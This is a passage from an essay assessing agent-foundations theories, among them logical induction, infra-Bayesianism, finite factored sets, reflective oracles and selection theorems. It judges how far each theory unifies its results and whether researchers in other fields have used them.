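Garrabrant and colleagues took 17 requirements for good reasoning from earlier literature. They write that they designed their algorithm to meet only two: a computer must be able to run it, and no efficient strategy may exploit it. Ten others follow from these, including long-run consistency, calibration (about 30 per cent of the sentences given a probability of 30 per cent should be true), a workable form of conditional probability, accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs, and trust in one's future beliefs.

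The score is less impressive because Garrabrant had been looking for consistency and frequencies. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), published that April, presented two partial solutions. One recognized logical relations between sentences, for example that a program cannot output both an odd number and an even number, before anyone had run the program. The other recognized frequencies, such as each digit appearing about one time in ten in π. The methods for one problem didn't seem to help with the other, and MIRI asked for an algorithm that could do both. In the September announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Nate Soares explained that logical induction came out of Garrabrant's attempts to find one.

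Garrabrant had found the central idea in February, two months before the April post described the combination as an open problem. The post therefore doesn't show that MIRI stated the problem before solving it, although Garrabrant had been trying to combine the two abilities since 2015. Frequencies and logical relations count as accommodation under the use-novelty standard, because he would have dropped any criterion that failed to deliver them.

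The remaining results include calibration, conditional probability, introspection and self-trust. The first algorithm that combined the two original abilities already had nearly all the properties in the final paper. Six more months of work made the theory cleaner but hardly changed the algorithm, so nobody seems to have adjusted the criterion to get the extra results.

People outside the programme had also wanted several of these properties. Rudolf Carnap wanted reasoners to avoid certainty about unproved statements, and the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that someone who knows something should know that she knows it. So Lakatos's complaint that Carnap's problems were self-made doesn't apply to logical induction.

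Self-trust is the most surprising of the extra properties. Conditional on its future probability for a sentence being above 95 per cent, a logical inductor (any sequence of prices that meets the criterion) now gives the sentence a probability of at least about 95 per cent. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems might suggest an obstacle to this, since they show that a consistent formal system of ordinary strength cannot prove its own consistency. Sentences about the inductor's own prices also cause no contradiction. If a sentence for each day *n* means "my price on day *n* is below 80 cents", its price on day *n* approaches 80 cents as *n* grows, and no efficient trader can tell on which side of 80 it will fall. Continuity also explains this, although the construction needed it anyway to make stable prices exist.

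Five of the 17 requirements remain unmet or unsettled. One is that a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a general law should become certain of it, but no computable method can do this and also be consistent in the long run. The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical, and it cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues are unsure how well it handles questions about what would follow if a false statement were true, and they doubt that it fully explains how already known facts, such as Mercury's orbit, can support a new theory.

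Even the positive results hold only in the long run. No computable rule can give the day by which each theorem's price comes within a chosen distance of $1 and stays there. A computer could use such a rule to decide which sentences are theorems, and Turing showed that this is impossible. Logical induction is a good definition of reasonable belief about mathematics, but it therefore gives almost no information about how a real reasoner will behave on a given day.

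### One argument or a list

A critic might still call the criterion a disguised list, because "no efficient trader can exploit these prices" means that trader 1 can't, trader 2 can't, and so on without end. Anyone can define a good reasoner as one with no detectable faults and then prove that it lacks each particular fault.

Philip Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification* (1981) proposes that a theory unifies its subject if a few patterns of argument yield many conclusions and the patterns are stringent, meaning that they restrict what anyone can put into them. The pattern "God wills that A, so A" yields every conclusion, but it doesn't unify anything because A can be any statement. The trader argument is stringent by this test because each property needs its own trader, which must act efficiently and with limited risk, and no such trader exists for some of the 17 requirements.

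The theorem that suitable prices exist is an even better answer. A list of requirements may be impossible to meet together, and MIRI's researchers had found even two of these hard to combine. The proof shows that a computer can meet the whole infinite list at once.

Some of the apparent unity is easy to achieve, however. Any method that learns every frequency will learn a frequency of 100 per cent, so the step from frequencies to theorems doesn't require a market. The harder part of the 2016 problem was relating sentences whose individual probabilities are unknown. If two sentences exclude each other, a trader can sell one share of each whenever they cost more than $1 together, because at most one will pay out. The trader can do this without an opinion about which sentence is true. Earlier ways of combining expert predictions had nothing quite like this.

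Wayne Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), measured unification by how much a theory *h* makes one phenomenon informative about another:

U = log₂ [ P(p₂ | p₁, h) / P(p₂ | h) ] − log₂ [ P(p₂ | p₁) / P(p₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are two observations. In the sodium lamp experiment, suppose there are ten equally likely wavelengths, and each produces a different fringe spacing in each of two instruments. Under the wave theory, a particular spacing in the second instrument has probability 0.1 at first, and probability 1 once the wavelength is known from the first instrument. The first term is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the two readings are independent without the wave theory, the second term is 0 and U is 3.3 bits. A theory that just lists both readings makes each certain from the start, so its U is 0.

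Logical induction also scores 0 by this measure, because its criterion implies each property with certainty, so learning one property can't make another more probable. Myrvold meant the measure for theories that leave some questions for observation to settle. It suits claims about real data better than relations among theorems, for which Kitcher's test is more useful.

### Sets of probabilities and Newcomb's problem

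Logical induction is a theory of belief, whereas infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor) have developed since 2020, covers both learning and acting. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it mainly as a remedy for a weakness in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible observation, and the usual guarantees hold only if the true environment is on the list. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy pointed out that an agent has to work with all its hypotheses and so is more complex than any of them. An environment that contains the agent, or another agent like it, therefore cannot be on the list.

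In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis might fix how half of the environment behaves and allow anything in the other half. The agent rates each action by its worst expected result over the set and picks the action with the best rating. Suppose a hypothesis allows slot machine A to pay $1 with any probability from 0.4 to 0.9, and fixes the probability for machine B at 0.5. The worst expected payout is 40 cents for A and 50 cents for B, so the agent plays B.

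Isaac Levi and Peter Walley had already developed theories of belief based on sets of probability distributions, and economists had used axioms about preferences to derive the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case expected utility. Kosoy and Appel's contribution was to combine these ideas with a theory of learning.

Kosoy also claims that the theory basically solves Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Many decision theorists think an agent should take only the closed box, because agents who do so end up rich. The infra-Bayesian version uses a set of two environments, one for each prediction, and adds the convention that an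 agent whose choice contradicts the prediction receives an infinite reward.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A wrong prediction is never the worst case, so the agent takes only the closed box. The convention is meant to remove impossible combinations from the calculation, though it may look arbitrary.

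The two problems are worth treating together because a predictor that can model the agent is the sort of environment that doesn't fit into an ordinary agent's list of hypotheses. But their solutions rely on different assumptions. An optimistic agent, which rates each action by its best case, would also rate the closed box at $1,000,000 and both boxes at $1,000 if a wrong prediction brought an infinite penalty. The solution to Newcomb's problem therefore depends on the set of environments and the convention about wrong predictions, but not on pessimism. Pessimism is needed for learning, where it lets the agent guarantee a certain level of reward whenever some hypothesis in its list is true. The theory unifies the two problems only partially, because it describes environments the same way in both but needs an extra assumption for each.

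### How fast an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

The learning results are more solid. In a robust bandit problem, a learner makes one choice in each of *T* rounds. An adversary then picks a probability distribution from the set that the true hypothesis allows for that choice, and the learner sees an outcome. If *V* is the best worst-case reward per round that a learner who knew the true hypothesis could secure, then

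regret = *T* × *V* − expected total reward

This standard is easier to meet than the best possible performance. In the slot machine example, *V* is 50 cents, so a learner who plays B for 1,000 rounds has zero regret, even if A would have paid out 900 times.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) showed that a learner's regret need grow no faster than √*T* for a large class of such problems with linear structure, but did not show that a computer could run the learner in reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) found a special case where a computer can do so. In that case, choices and outcomes are points inside balls, rewards are linear, and the unknown hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate each choice to its average outcome.

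In a simplified version of their method, the learner keeps a region of average outcomes it considers possible and makes the choice with the best worst case inside that region. It repeats the choice for a block of *n* rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average lies inside the region, the learner has received roughly the reward it counted on. If not, it enlarges the region to include the new average. This can happen only about log *n* times, because each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor and the region can't grow far beyond the averages that are actually possible.

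The learner therefore wastes only a few blocks of length *n*. In the others, random noise leaves an error of about 1/√*n* per round. Apart from constants and logarithms, total regret is at most

*n* + *T*/√*n*

With a million rounds and blocks of 10,000, both terms are 10,000. The full method reduces the total to about √*T*, or 1,000. No method can achieve slower growth in general, because ordinary linear bandit problems, a special case, are known to require √*T*.

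Someone who knew the literature on bandits would have guessed this rate, and optimism about whatever one has not yet learned is a standard principle in that field. Notably, the rate still holds when each hypothesis describes only part of the environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes hypotheses that are even more partial. Such a hypothesis is more like advice than a model of the world. In each situation, it specifies one action to take and predicts that the action's immediate reward plus a score for the next situation will reach a certain average. It makes no predictions about any other action.

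Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that several small generalizations of their special case are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. They also regard an older puzzle about several learners as unsolved. If Alice's method for learning about Bob is not among the strategies Bob considers possible, Bob's own guarantees fail. Nobody has found a general and natural class of strategies that includes the methods for learning that class, although constructions called reflective oracles have brought some progress.

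*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the approach to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. Agents built to maximize worst-case reward would be expected to do better in the worst case, so this result supports the method but adds little support for the theory.

### Inferring which variable came first

Finite factored sets have a more direct connection to data. The standard theory of causal inference, due largely to Judea Pearl, represents causal relationships as arrows between variables chosen in advance. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) instead starts from a set of possible worlds and ways of splitting it into independent factors. Each combination of factor values identifies exactly one world, as a row and a column identify one square on a chessboard.

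The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's history. Garrabrant proved that variables are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent, and extended this to cases where other information is given. The definition of history therefore accounts for both independence and time.

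Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, and Y is a copy of X that is flipped with probability 0.1, whatever the value of X. The four possibilities then have these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| X = 1 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Suppose someone wants to work out from this table alone whether X or Y came first. An arrow from X to Y fits the table as well as an arrow from Y to X. But she can also use a third variable, X xor Y, which is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they agree. This variable is independent of X, because it equals 1 with probability 0.1 whatever X is. Y equals 1 with probability 0.34, so if Y and X xor Y were also independent, both would equal 1 with probability 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.034. The actual probability is 0.07, so they are dependent.

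Assume that independence in the data reflects orthogonality rather than coincidence. Then the histories of X and X xor Y have no factor in common. Since Y and X xor Y together determine X, every factor in the history of X must be in the history of Y or of X xor Y. None is in the history of X xor Y, so all are in the history of Y, and X comes no later than Y. Because Y is not independent of X xor Y, their histories share at least one factor, which the history of X lacks. X therefore comes strictly before Y.

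Y could have come first, but only by a numerical coincidence. X would have to differ from Y with probability 0.07/0.34, about 0.21, when Y is 1, and with probability 0.03/0.66, about 0.05, when Y is 0. A small change in any one of these numbers on its own would break the independence. The inference is fragile for the same reason. If the probability of a flip depended even slightly on X, or if X were 1 exactly half the time, the order could no longer be inferred from the data.

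Myrvold's measure works here because the theory makes a pattern of independence informative about time. Suppose each order had probability 1/2 before anyone looked at the table. Given the theory and the table, the probability that X came first is close to 1, a gain of about 1 bit. The table would have told someone who saw no connection between statistics and time nothing about the order, so U is also about 1 bit.

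The comparison changes if the rival knows some causal inference. Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf had already inferred causal direction by testing whether one variable equals the other plus independent noise, in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (2011). With addition modulo 2, X xor Y is that noise, and their method also puts X first. Pearl's approach does too if someone supplies X xor Y as a third variable. Finite factored sets give a reason to consider such variables and don't require assuming additive noise. But temporal inference was Garrabrant's stated purpose, and people in causal inference already had a method for the simplest example.

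Later work makes a better case for the theory. In *Factored Space Models* (2024), Scott Garrabrant, Matthias Georg Mayer, Magdalena Wache and colleagues applied the idea to variables at different levels of detail, such as the pixels of an image and the positions of the objects in it. The positions are functions of the pixels, and causal graphs handle such exact dependence badly because, in general, no graph has all the independences of the data and no others. The paper solves this existing problem by proving a general equivalence between structural and statistical independence, which includes the standard theorem about causal graphs as a special case.

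### Blackwell's theorem and good regulators

In a smaller unification that goes in the opposite direction, an established theorem absorbs one about agents. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision if and only if the first, with noise added, can imitate the second. The theorem about agents is the good regulator theorem, which concerns the claim that a successful controller must contain a model of what it controls.

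Suppose a controller stores a summary of its observations and discards the rest. If it can still do as well at every task as a controller that kept everything, Blackwell's theorem implies that the summary is as informative about the hidden state as the full observations. The summary must therefore determine the probability of each hidden state, which is a natural meaning for "model" here. The argument fails if the controller has only one task. A thermostat, for example, needs to store only whether the room is too cold.

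The single assumption of success at every task yields both the statistical result and a version of the claim about controllers. But most of the credit belongs to Blackwell, and a statistician who had never heard of agent foundations would have expected the conclusion.

### When proofs become cheap

AI systems have changed how much a new theorem counts as evidence. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

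A difficult theorem used to be modest evidence that its definitions were good, because mathematicians rarely spent years on bad definitions and seldom proved much when they did. Suppose, for illustration, that good definitions would yield a difficult theorem within a few years with probability 0.5, and poor definitions with probability 0.1. The theorem would then be five times as likely with good definitions as with poor ones. If AI raises the two probabilities to 0.95 and 0.8, that ratio falls to about 1.2. A long list of proved results about a formal notion of agency will soon be only weak evidence that the notion is a good one, because AI will be able to prove such results on request.

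In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, objected in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* to the use of famous problems as benchmarks for AI. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solutions are only a proxy for understanding. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) also describes expanding human understanding as the main goal of mathematics. By this standard, a unifying result keeps more of its value than a solution to an isolated problem. If an AI had proved calibration, self-trust and the other properties for a dozen unrelated algorithms, mathematicians would have had more theorems in 2016 but less insight into why the properties belong together.

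Unification also has a weakness, because AI can search for definitions. Garrabrant took months to find one criterion that met his two original aims. A machine could try a million criteria and report the one that implies the most attractive properties, which would be accommodation on a scale no human theorist could manage. A reader would need to know how many candidates the machine tried and which properties the search was set up to target.

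The same systems also make some tests easier. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a proof checker such as Lean can verify, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Researchers can use this code to trace which assumptions each result depends on. If half of a theory's theorems use one set of assumptions and the rest use another, the theory has combined two groups of results without unifying them.

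Researchers could also measure how much a theory helps solve problems by giving an AI system open problems from outside agent foundations, both with and without the theory's definitions. If the definitions led to more solutions or much shorter proofs, the theory would deserve some credit. The results without the definitions would provide a baseline, which theories of agency have usually lacked.

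## Results taken up in other fields

Now that AI can produce proofs on request, another researcher's decision to use a result may be better evidence of its value than the proof is. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of use. The weakest is citing a theory only to explain why a question matters. Researchers may also borrow a definition, use a theorem in one of their own proofs, or build a method into a working system. A rough test is to imagine that the borrowed work had never existed. A paper that cited it only for motivation would lose a sentence from its introduction, while a proof that depended on it would have a gap that someone must fill.

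To succeed by this standard, a theory of agency has to supply a result that people outside the field use. Use by the result's inventors is weaker evidence, since they naturally look for applications. Borrowing a result from another field doesn't count. Logical induction, for example, relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but the credit for that theorem goes to Brouwer.

### Agents that predict one another

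The best example of a result taken up in another field is a device called a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). It deals with a circularity that arises when agents predict each other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has read the other's source code. If the first is going to play heads, the second can predict this and play tails. But then the first can predict tails and play tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it would play heads. No pair of choices is consistent, and if each program runs the other to predict it, neither ever finishes.

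Classical game theory avoids the problem by letting players randomize, but it treats players as a special kind of object, listed separately in the description of every game. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent's opponent to be an ordinary part of its environment, like a rock or a cloud.

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where M may consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

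This exception prevents a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where random answers are allowed.

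In matching pennies, let *p* be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and *q* the probability that the second does. The first player wins *q* dollars on average by choosing heads and 1 − *q* by choosing tails. To find out which is better, its program describes a coin that comes up 1 with probability

(*q* − (1 − *q*) + 1) / 2 = *q*

and asks the oracle whether this is more than 1/2. It plays heads if the answer is yes. The second player does the same with its own winnings, so the oracle's rules require that:

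*p* = 1 if *q* > 1/2, and *p* = 0 if *q* < 1/2

*q* = 0 if *p* > 1/2, and *q* = 1 if *p* < 1/2

Only *p* = *q* = 1/2 satisfies both lines. It is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues proved more generally that when agents of this kind play each other, a reflective oracle always leads them to a Nash equilibrium, and each Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

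At this stage, most of the ideas still came from game theory and were applied in agent foundations. John Nash had introduced the equilibrium concept in 1950, and for certain finite sets of questions, the existence of a suitable oracle follows from the existence of Nash equilibria. Game theorists had gained a new justification for a concept they already used.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists also had an unsolved problem of their own. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, update their beliefs about each other's strategies by Bayes' theorem, and maximize their expected payoff. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is called a grain of truth.

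It is hard to ensure that each player's list of the other's possible strategies includes the other's best response, as in Kosoy and Pathak's puzzle about Alice and Bob. If Alice's best response is missing from Bob's list and he adds it, his beliefs change, and his own best response may change to one that is missing from Alice's list.

Some small lists of strategies do contain a best response to any beliefs about which strategy on the list the other player is using. One example is for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The list consists of the strategies "cooperate until round *t* or until the other player defects, then defect forever", for every *t* including infinity. It loses this property if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Later game theorists mostly proved that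 lists with various attractive properties could not exist.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used reflective oracles to construct a far larger class. It contains everything that a program with access to a reflective oracle can compute, including every computable strategy. A Bayesian agent's prediction is a weighted average over all these programs. Some of them never produce an output, but the oracle assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1 in a consistent way. A program with access to the oracle can therefore compute the average, so the agent's prediction is also in the class.

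The agent can also find its best action using only a program and the oracle. If two actions have expected values of 0.7 and 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent describes a coin that comes up 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than 1/2. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal. Since each player can find a best response this way, every player's strategy is one that the others consider possible.

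No computer can consult a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate one. The program lists all the questions and gives provisional answers to the first few. It then adds one question at a time and makes the answers more precise, going back to change earlier answers whenever it finds no consistent way to continue. Each answer eventually settles toward a final value, but nobody can tell when it is close.

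A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know what game they are in. Suppose that in matching pennies the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always plays heads. The second player loses two rounds out of three and could do better. But if she believes that any other move would probably bring her no reward ever again, she never tries one and never learns that she is wrong. Leike and colleagues' main theorem therefore concerns players who use Thompson sampling. Such a player occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to her belief in it, and acts as if it were true. This makes her explore enough that play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game.

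Taylor and Fallenstein had helped to invent reflective oracles, so the original group was applying its own work. But game theorists had posed the problem 23 years earlier, and the proof relied on the theorem about reflective oracles.

The 2016 solution was less complete than the paper's title suggested. For Kalai and Lehrer's own setting, in which Bayesian players know the game, Leike and colleagues wrote only that the 1993 theorem immediately implied convergence. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, say that the 2016 paper did not fully and correctly formulate or prove a solution for this setting, and they provide one. Leike and Taylor worked on both papers. The correction came nine years later, which suggests that few people had been relying on this part of the result.

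### Embedded universal predictive intelligence

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and eleven colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind then applied reflective oracles to the theory of multi-agent learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment behaves the same way while the agent learns, which is false when the environment contains other learners. AIXI can handle a changing environment, but its hypotheses describe only the world outside it. In the new theory, each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe as a program that generates the agent's own actions along with its observations. The agent's choice can therefore be evidence about other agents that resemble it.

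Suppose such an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent assigns probability 0.9 to its opponent making the same choice it does. It expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. A player who treats the two choices as independent always expects more from defecting. Philosophers call the first way of reasoning evidential decision theory and the second causal decision theory.

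Meulemans and colleagues also explain why an agent might expect others to resemble it. Like AIXI, their agents give more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Suppose an agent and the rest of its universe each take 1,000 bits to describe separately, but only 1,100 bits together because the universe contains a near-copy of the agent. That universe gets a weight of roughly 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such beliefs always connect an agent's policy with its environment to some degree, whatever programming language one uses to measure description length.

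The first half of the paper assumes a grain of truth and does not need a reflective oracle. Under that assumption, and in some cases further conditions, the agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. The second half shows in two ways that agents with a grain of truth can exist.

Meulemans and colleagues follow the earlier papers closely in one of their arguments. They prove that a universe containing these agents is among the agents' own hypotheses, and they describe the proof as a minor variation on theorems from the 2016 and 2025 papers. The argument depends on the 2015 theorem that a reflective oracle exists, which comes from Fallenstein and colleagues, as does the definition of such an oracle. It also uses a proof by Wyeth and colleagues that programs can estimate, to any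 chosen precision, the probabilities completed by the oracle.

The alternative uses a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agents' shared method of prediction rather than about arbitrary programs. It ignores programs that never produce an output, whereas a reflective oracle can assign their probability arbitrarily. But all the agents must start with the same beliefs, and they can only approximate planning over an unlimited future. Meulemans and colleagues prove separately that this oracle exists, so their general conclusion would still hold without reflective oracles, although the new oracle handles self-reference similarly.

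None of the thirteen authors invented reflective oracles, so this is a use by outsiders, though not distant ones. Marcus Hutter, who proposed AIXI, co-wrote both this paper and Wyeth's, and the acknowledgements thank Wyeth. The paper also draws on agent foundations in weaker ways. Some of its listed open problems come from a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. It also discusses functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were settling what its decision procedure outputs wherever that procedure runs. Applying the theory requires asking what would have happened if a deterministic program had given a different output. Meulemans and colleagues consider this not yet well defined, and they aim for similar cooperation by other means.

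The theory is far from a working system, because its agents are impossible to compute and any practical version would probably lose the grain of truth. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, whose answers already contain a consistent set of mutual predictions, so the theory assumes part of the coordination it is meant to explain. Convergence also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since for any deterministic policy in any environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response.

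### Programs that read each other's code

Meulemans and colleagues also mention work on agents that can read each other's source code, but only to frame their own. Agent foundations initially borrowed from this line of work. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before making a move. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both players submit it, both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting anything else. Tennenholtz showed that programs of this kind can sustain a wide range of outcomes, provided each player gets at least as much as she could guarantee herself. But the method is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy of the program makes the two texts differ,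 and both programs then defect.

In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues described a program that searches for proofs instead of comparing texts. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Löb's theorem concerns formal systems that can express ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable, the system can also prove the statement itself.

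If the statement "both programs cooperate" is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and the statement is true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves the statement, and both programs cooperate. The programs don't need to have the same text. The original version placed no limit on the length of the proofs, but in 2019 Andrew Critch published a generalization of Löb's theorem that covers programs with limited resources.

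The problem came from game theory and the theorem from logic, and agent foundations contributed the connection between them and Critch's extension. Later work on program equilibrium has also aimed to make cooperation robust, but has not always needed Löb's theorem. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) achieves this without it, using a program that cooperates with some small probability, say 0.05, and otherwise simulates how the opponent would respond to it and copies the answer. If the opponent works the same way, each simulation starts another, but every level has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so the chain is about 20 levels long on average. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it.

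Oesterheld also works on AI safety, and Critch once worked at MIRI, so neither is a complete outsider. The best-known use of logical induction in decision theory also comes partly from people with such ties. Oesterheld wrote *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) with Demski, who worked at MIRI, and Vincent Conitzer, an established researcher in computational game theory. The paper describes agents with limited computing power facing a series of decisions. Logical induction has traders who bet on sentences, whereas this theory has hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. A rational agent has to keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those that deliver the rewards they promise. The theory also covers games between such agents. It adapts the definition of logical induction, and its main results needed new proofs.

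### How recent papers cite selection theorems

In 2021 Wentworth proposed looking for selection theorems, which are theorems about what internal structure a system must have if it performs well across a class of tasks. In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), Nayebi proves several theorems about world models and memory, calls them selection theorems, and cites Wentworth for this style of argument. The citation alone does not show that Nayebi drew more than this from Wentworth's work.

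Nayebi borrows a framing and the name for a type of theorem from Wentworth, but the proofs don't use any of Wentworth's results. They turn predictions into bets between two options and show that an agent with low regret seldom bets on the wrong one. Nayebi describes the central inequality as standard in learning theory and takes the treatment of hidden states from an existing branch of reinforcement learning.

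Nayebi builds more on Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), whose *General agents contain world models* left open what happens when an agent sees only part of its environment. They state their theorem in terms of Markov processes, temporal logic and failure rates, none of which comes from Wentworth. The same question dates back to the good regulator theorem of 1970, so someone would probably have tried to prove such theorems without Wentworth. Wentworth may have helped to make the question popular, but that would not show that Wentworth's theory is correct.

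### How much adoption proves

Other fields can take a decade or more to adopt a result. Ten years passed between the invention of reflective oracles and the Google paper, and nearly sixty between Löb's theorem and its use in the prisoner's dilemma. If nobody has yet used a theory from 2024, that is only weak evidence against it.

A theory can look better than it is because its subject is fashionable. Interest in agents that interact with one another has grown as companies have deployed more of them, and a theorem about such agents will attract users for reasons that have little to do with its merits. A small community can also make a result look more widely accepted than it is. Hutter, Leike and Taylor each worked on more than one paper about the grain of truth, so these papers are weaker evidence of wide acceptance than the same number by unconnected researchers would be.

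Even the use of reflective oracles gives no evidence about real agents. Meulemans and colleagues used them for their intended purpose, but the existence theorem shows only that agents who reason about each other without contradiction are logically possible. The theorem would have been just as useful in their proof if no animal, company or computer program reasoned in anything like this way.

Using the theory in a working system would provide better evidence, particularly if agents trained with a method from the theory cooperated more than agents trained with the best existing methods. Language models are a natural place to try this because they already predict their own outputs as well as their inputs. However, Meulemans and colleagues say that getting neural networks to approximate the kind of prediction their theory requires is a major open problem.

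## Selection theorems and what they prove

Unlike the existence theorem for reflective oracles, selection theorems are meant to cover any agent that performs well enough, no matter who built it or how they trained it. If a real agent meets the conditions of such a theorem, researchers can look inside it for the structure the theorem implies it must have.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that every successful controller models what it controls. They hoped to found a "theoretical neurology" on this claim because it would predict mechanisms that experimenters could look for in the brain.

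In their setting, an event in the system and an action by the regulator together determine an outcome *z*. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes:

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is 0 if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator minimizes it.

The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each event with one fixed action. Suppose a regulator responds to the same event sometimes with one action and sometimes with another. If the two actions lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall, so it isn't optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, a regulator that always chose one of them would do equally well and be simpler.

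Conant and Ashby call any rule that assigns an action to each event a model of the system. This is much weaker than the usual meaning of the word. Suppose closing the shutters of a greenhouse keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather. A regulator that always closes them is optimal. It assigns an action to every kind of weather, so by this definition it is a model of the weather, although it contains no information about the weather. Richens and colleagues make this objection about constant policies. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that merely copies its input would also count. He adds that the proof lets the regulator see the exact state of the system, which removes most of the need to model it.

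Conant and Ashby knew about some of these difficulties. They wrote that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex. They also noticed that "model" has so many definitions that one could make almost any claim true by choosing a suitable one. They thought their definition was natural enough to avoid this problem, but the greenhouse example suggests otherwise. Simple machines are also evidence against the ordinary reading of their title. A robot with two light sensors, each wired to the wheel on the opposite side, will steer towards a lamp without any apparent model of where the lamp is.

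### Wentworth's repair and his programme

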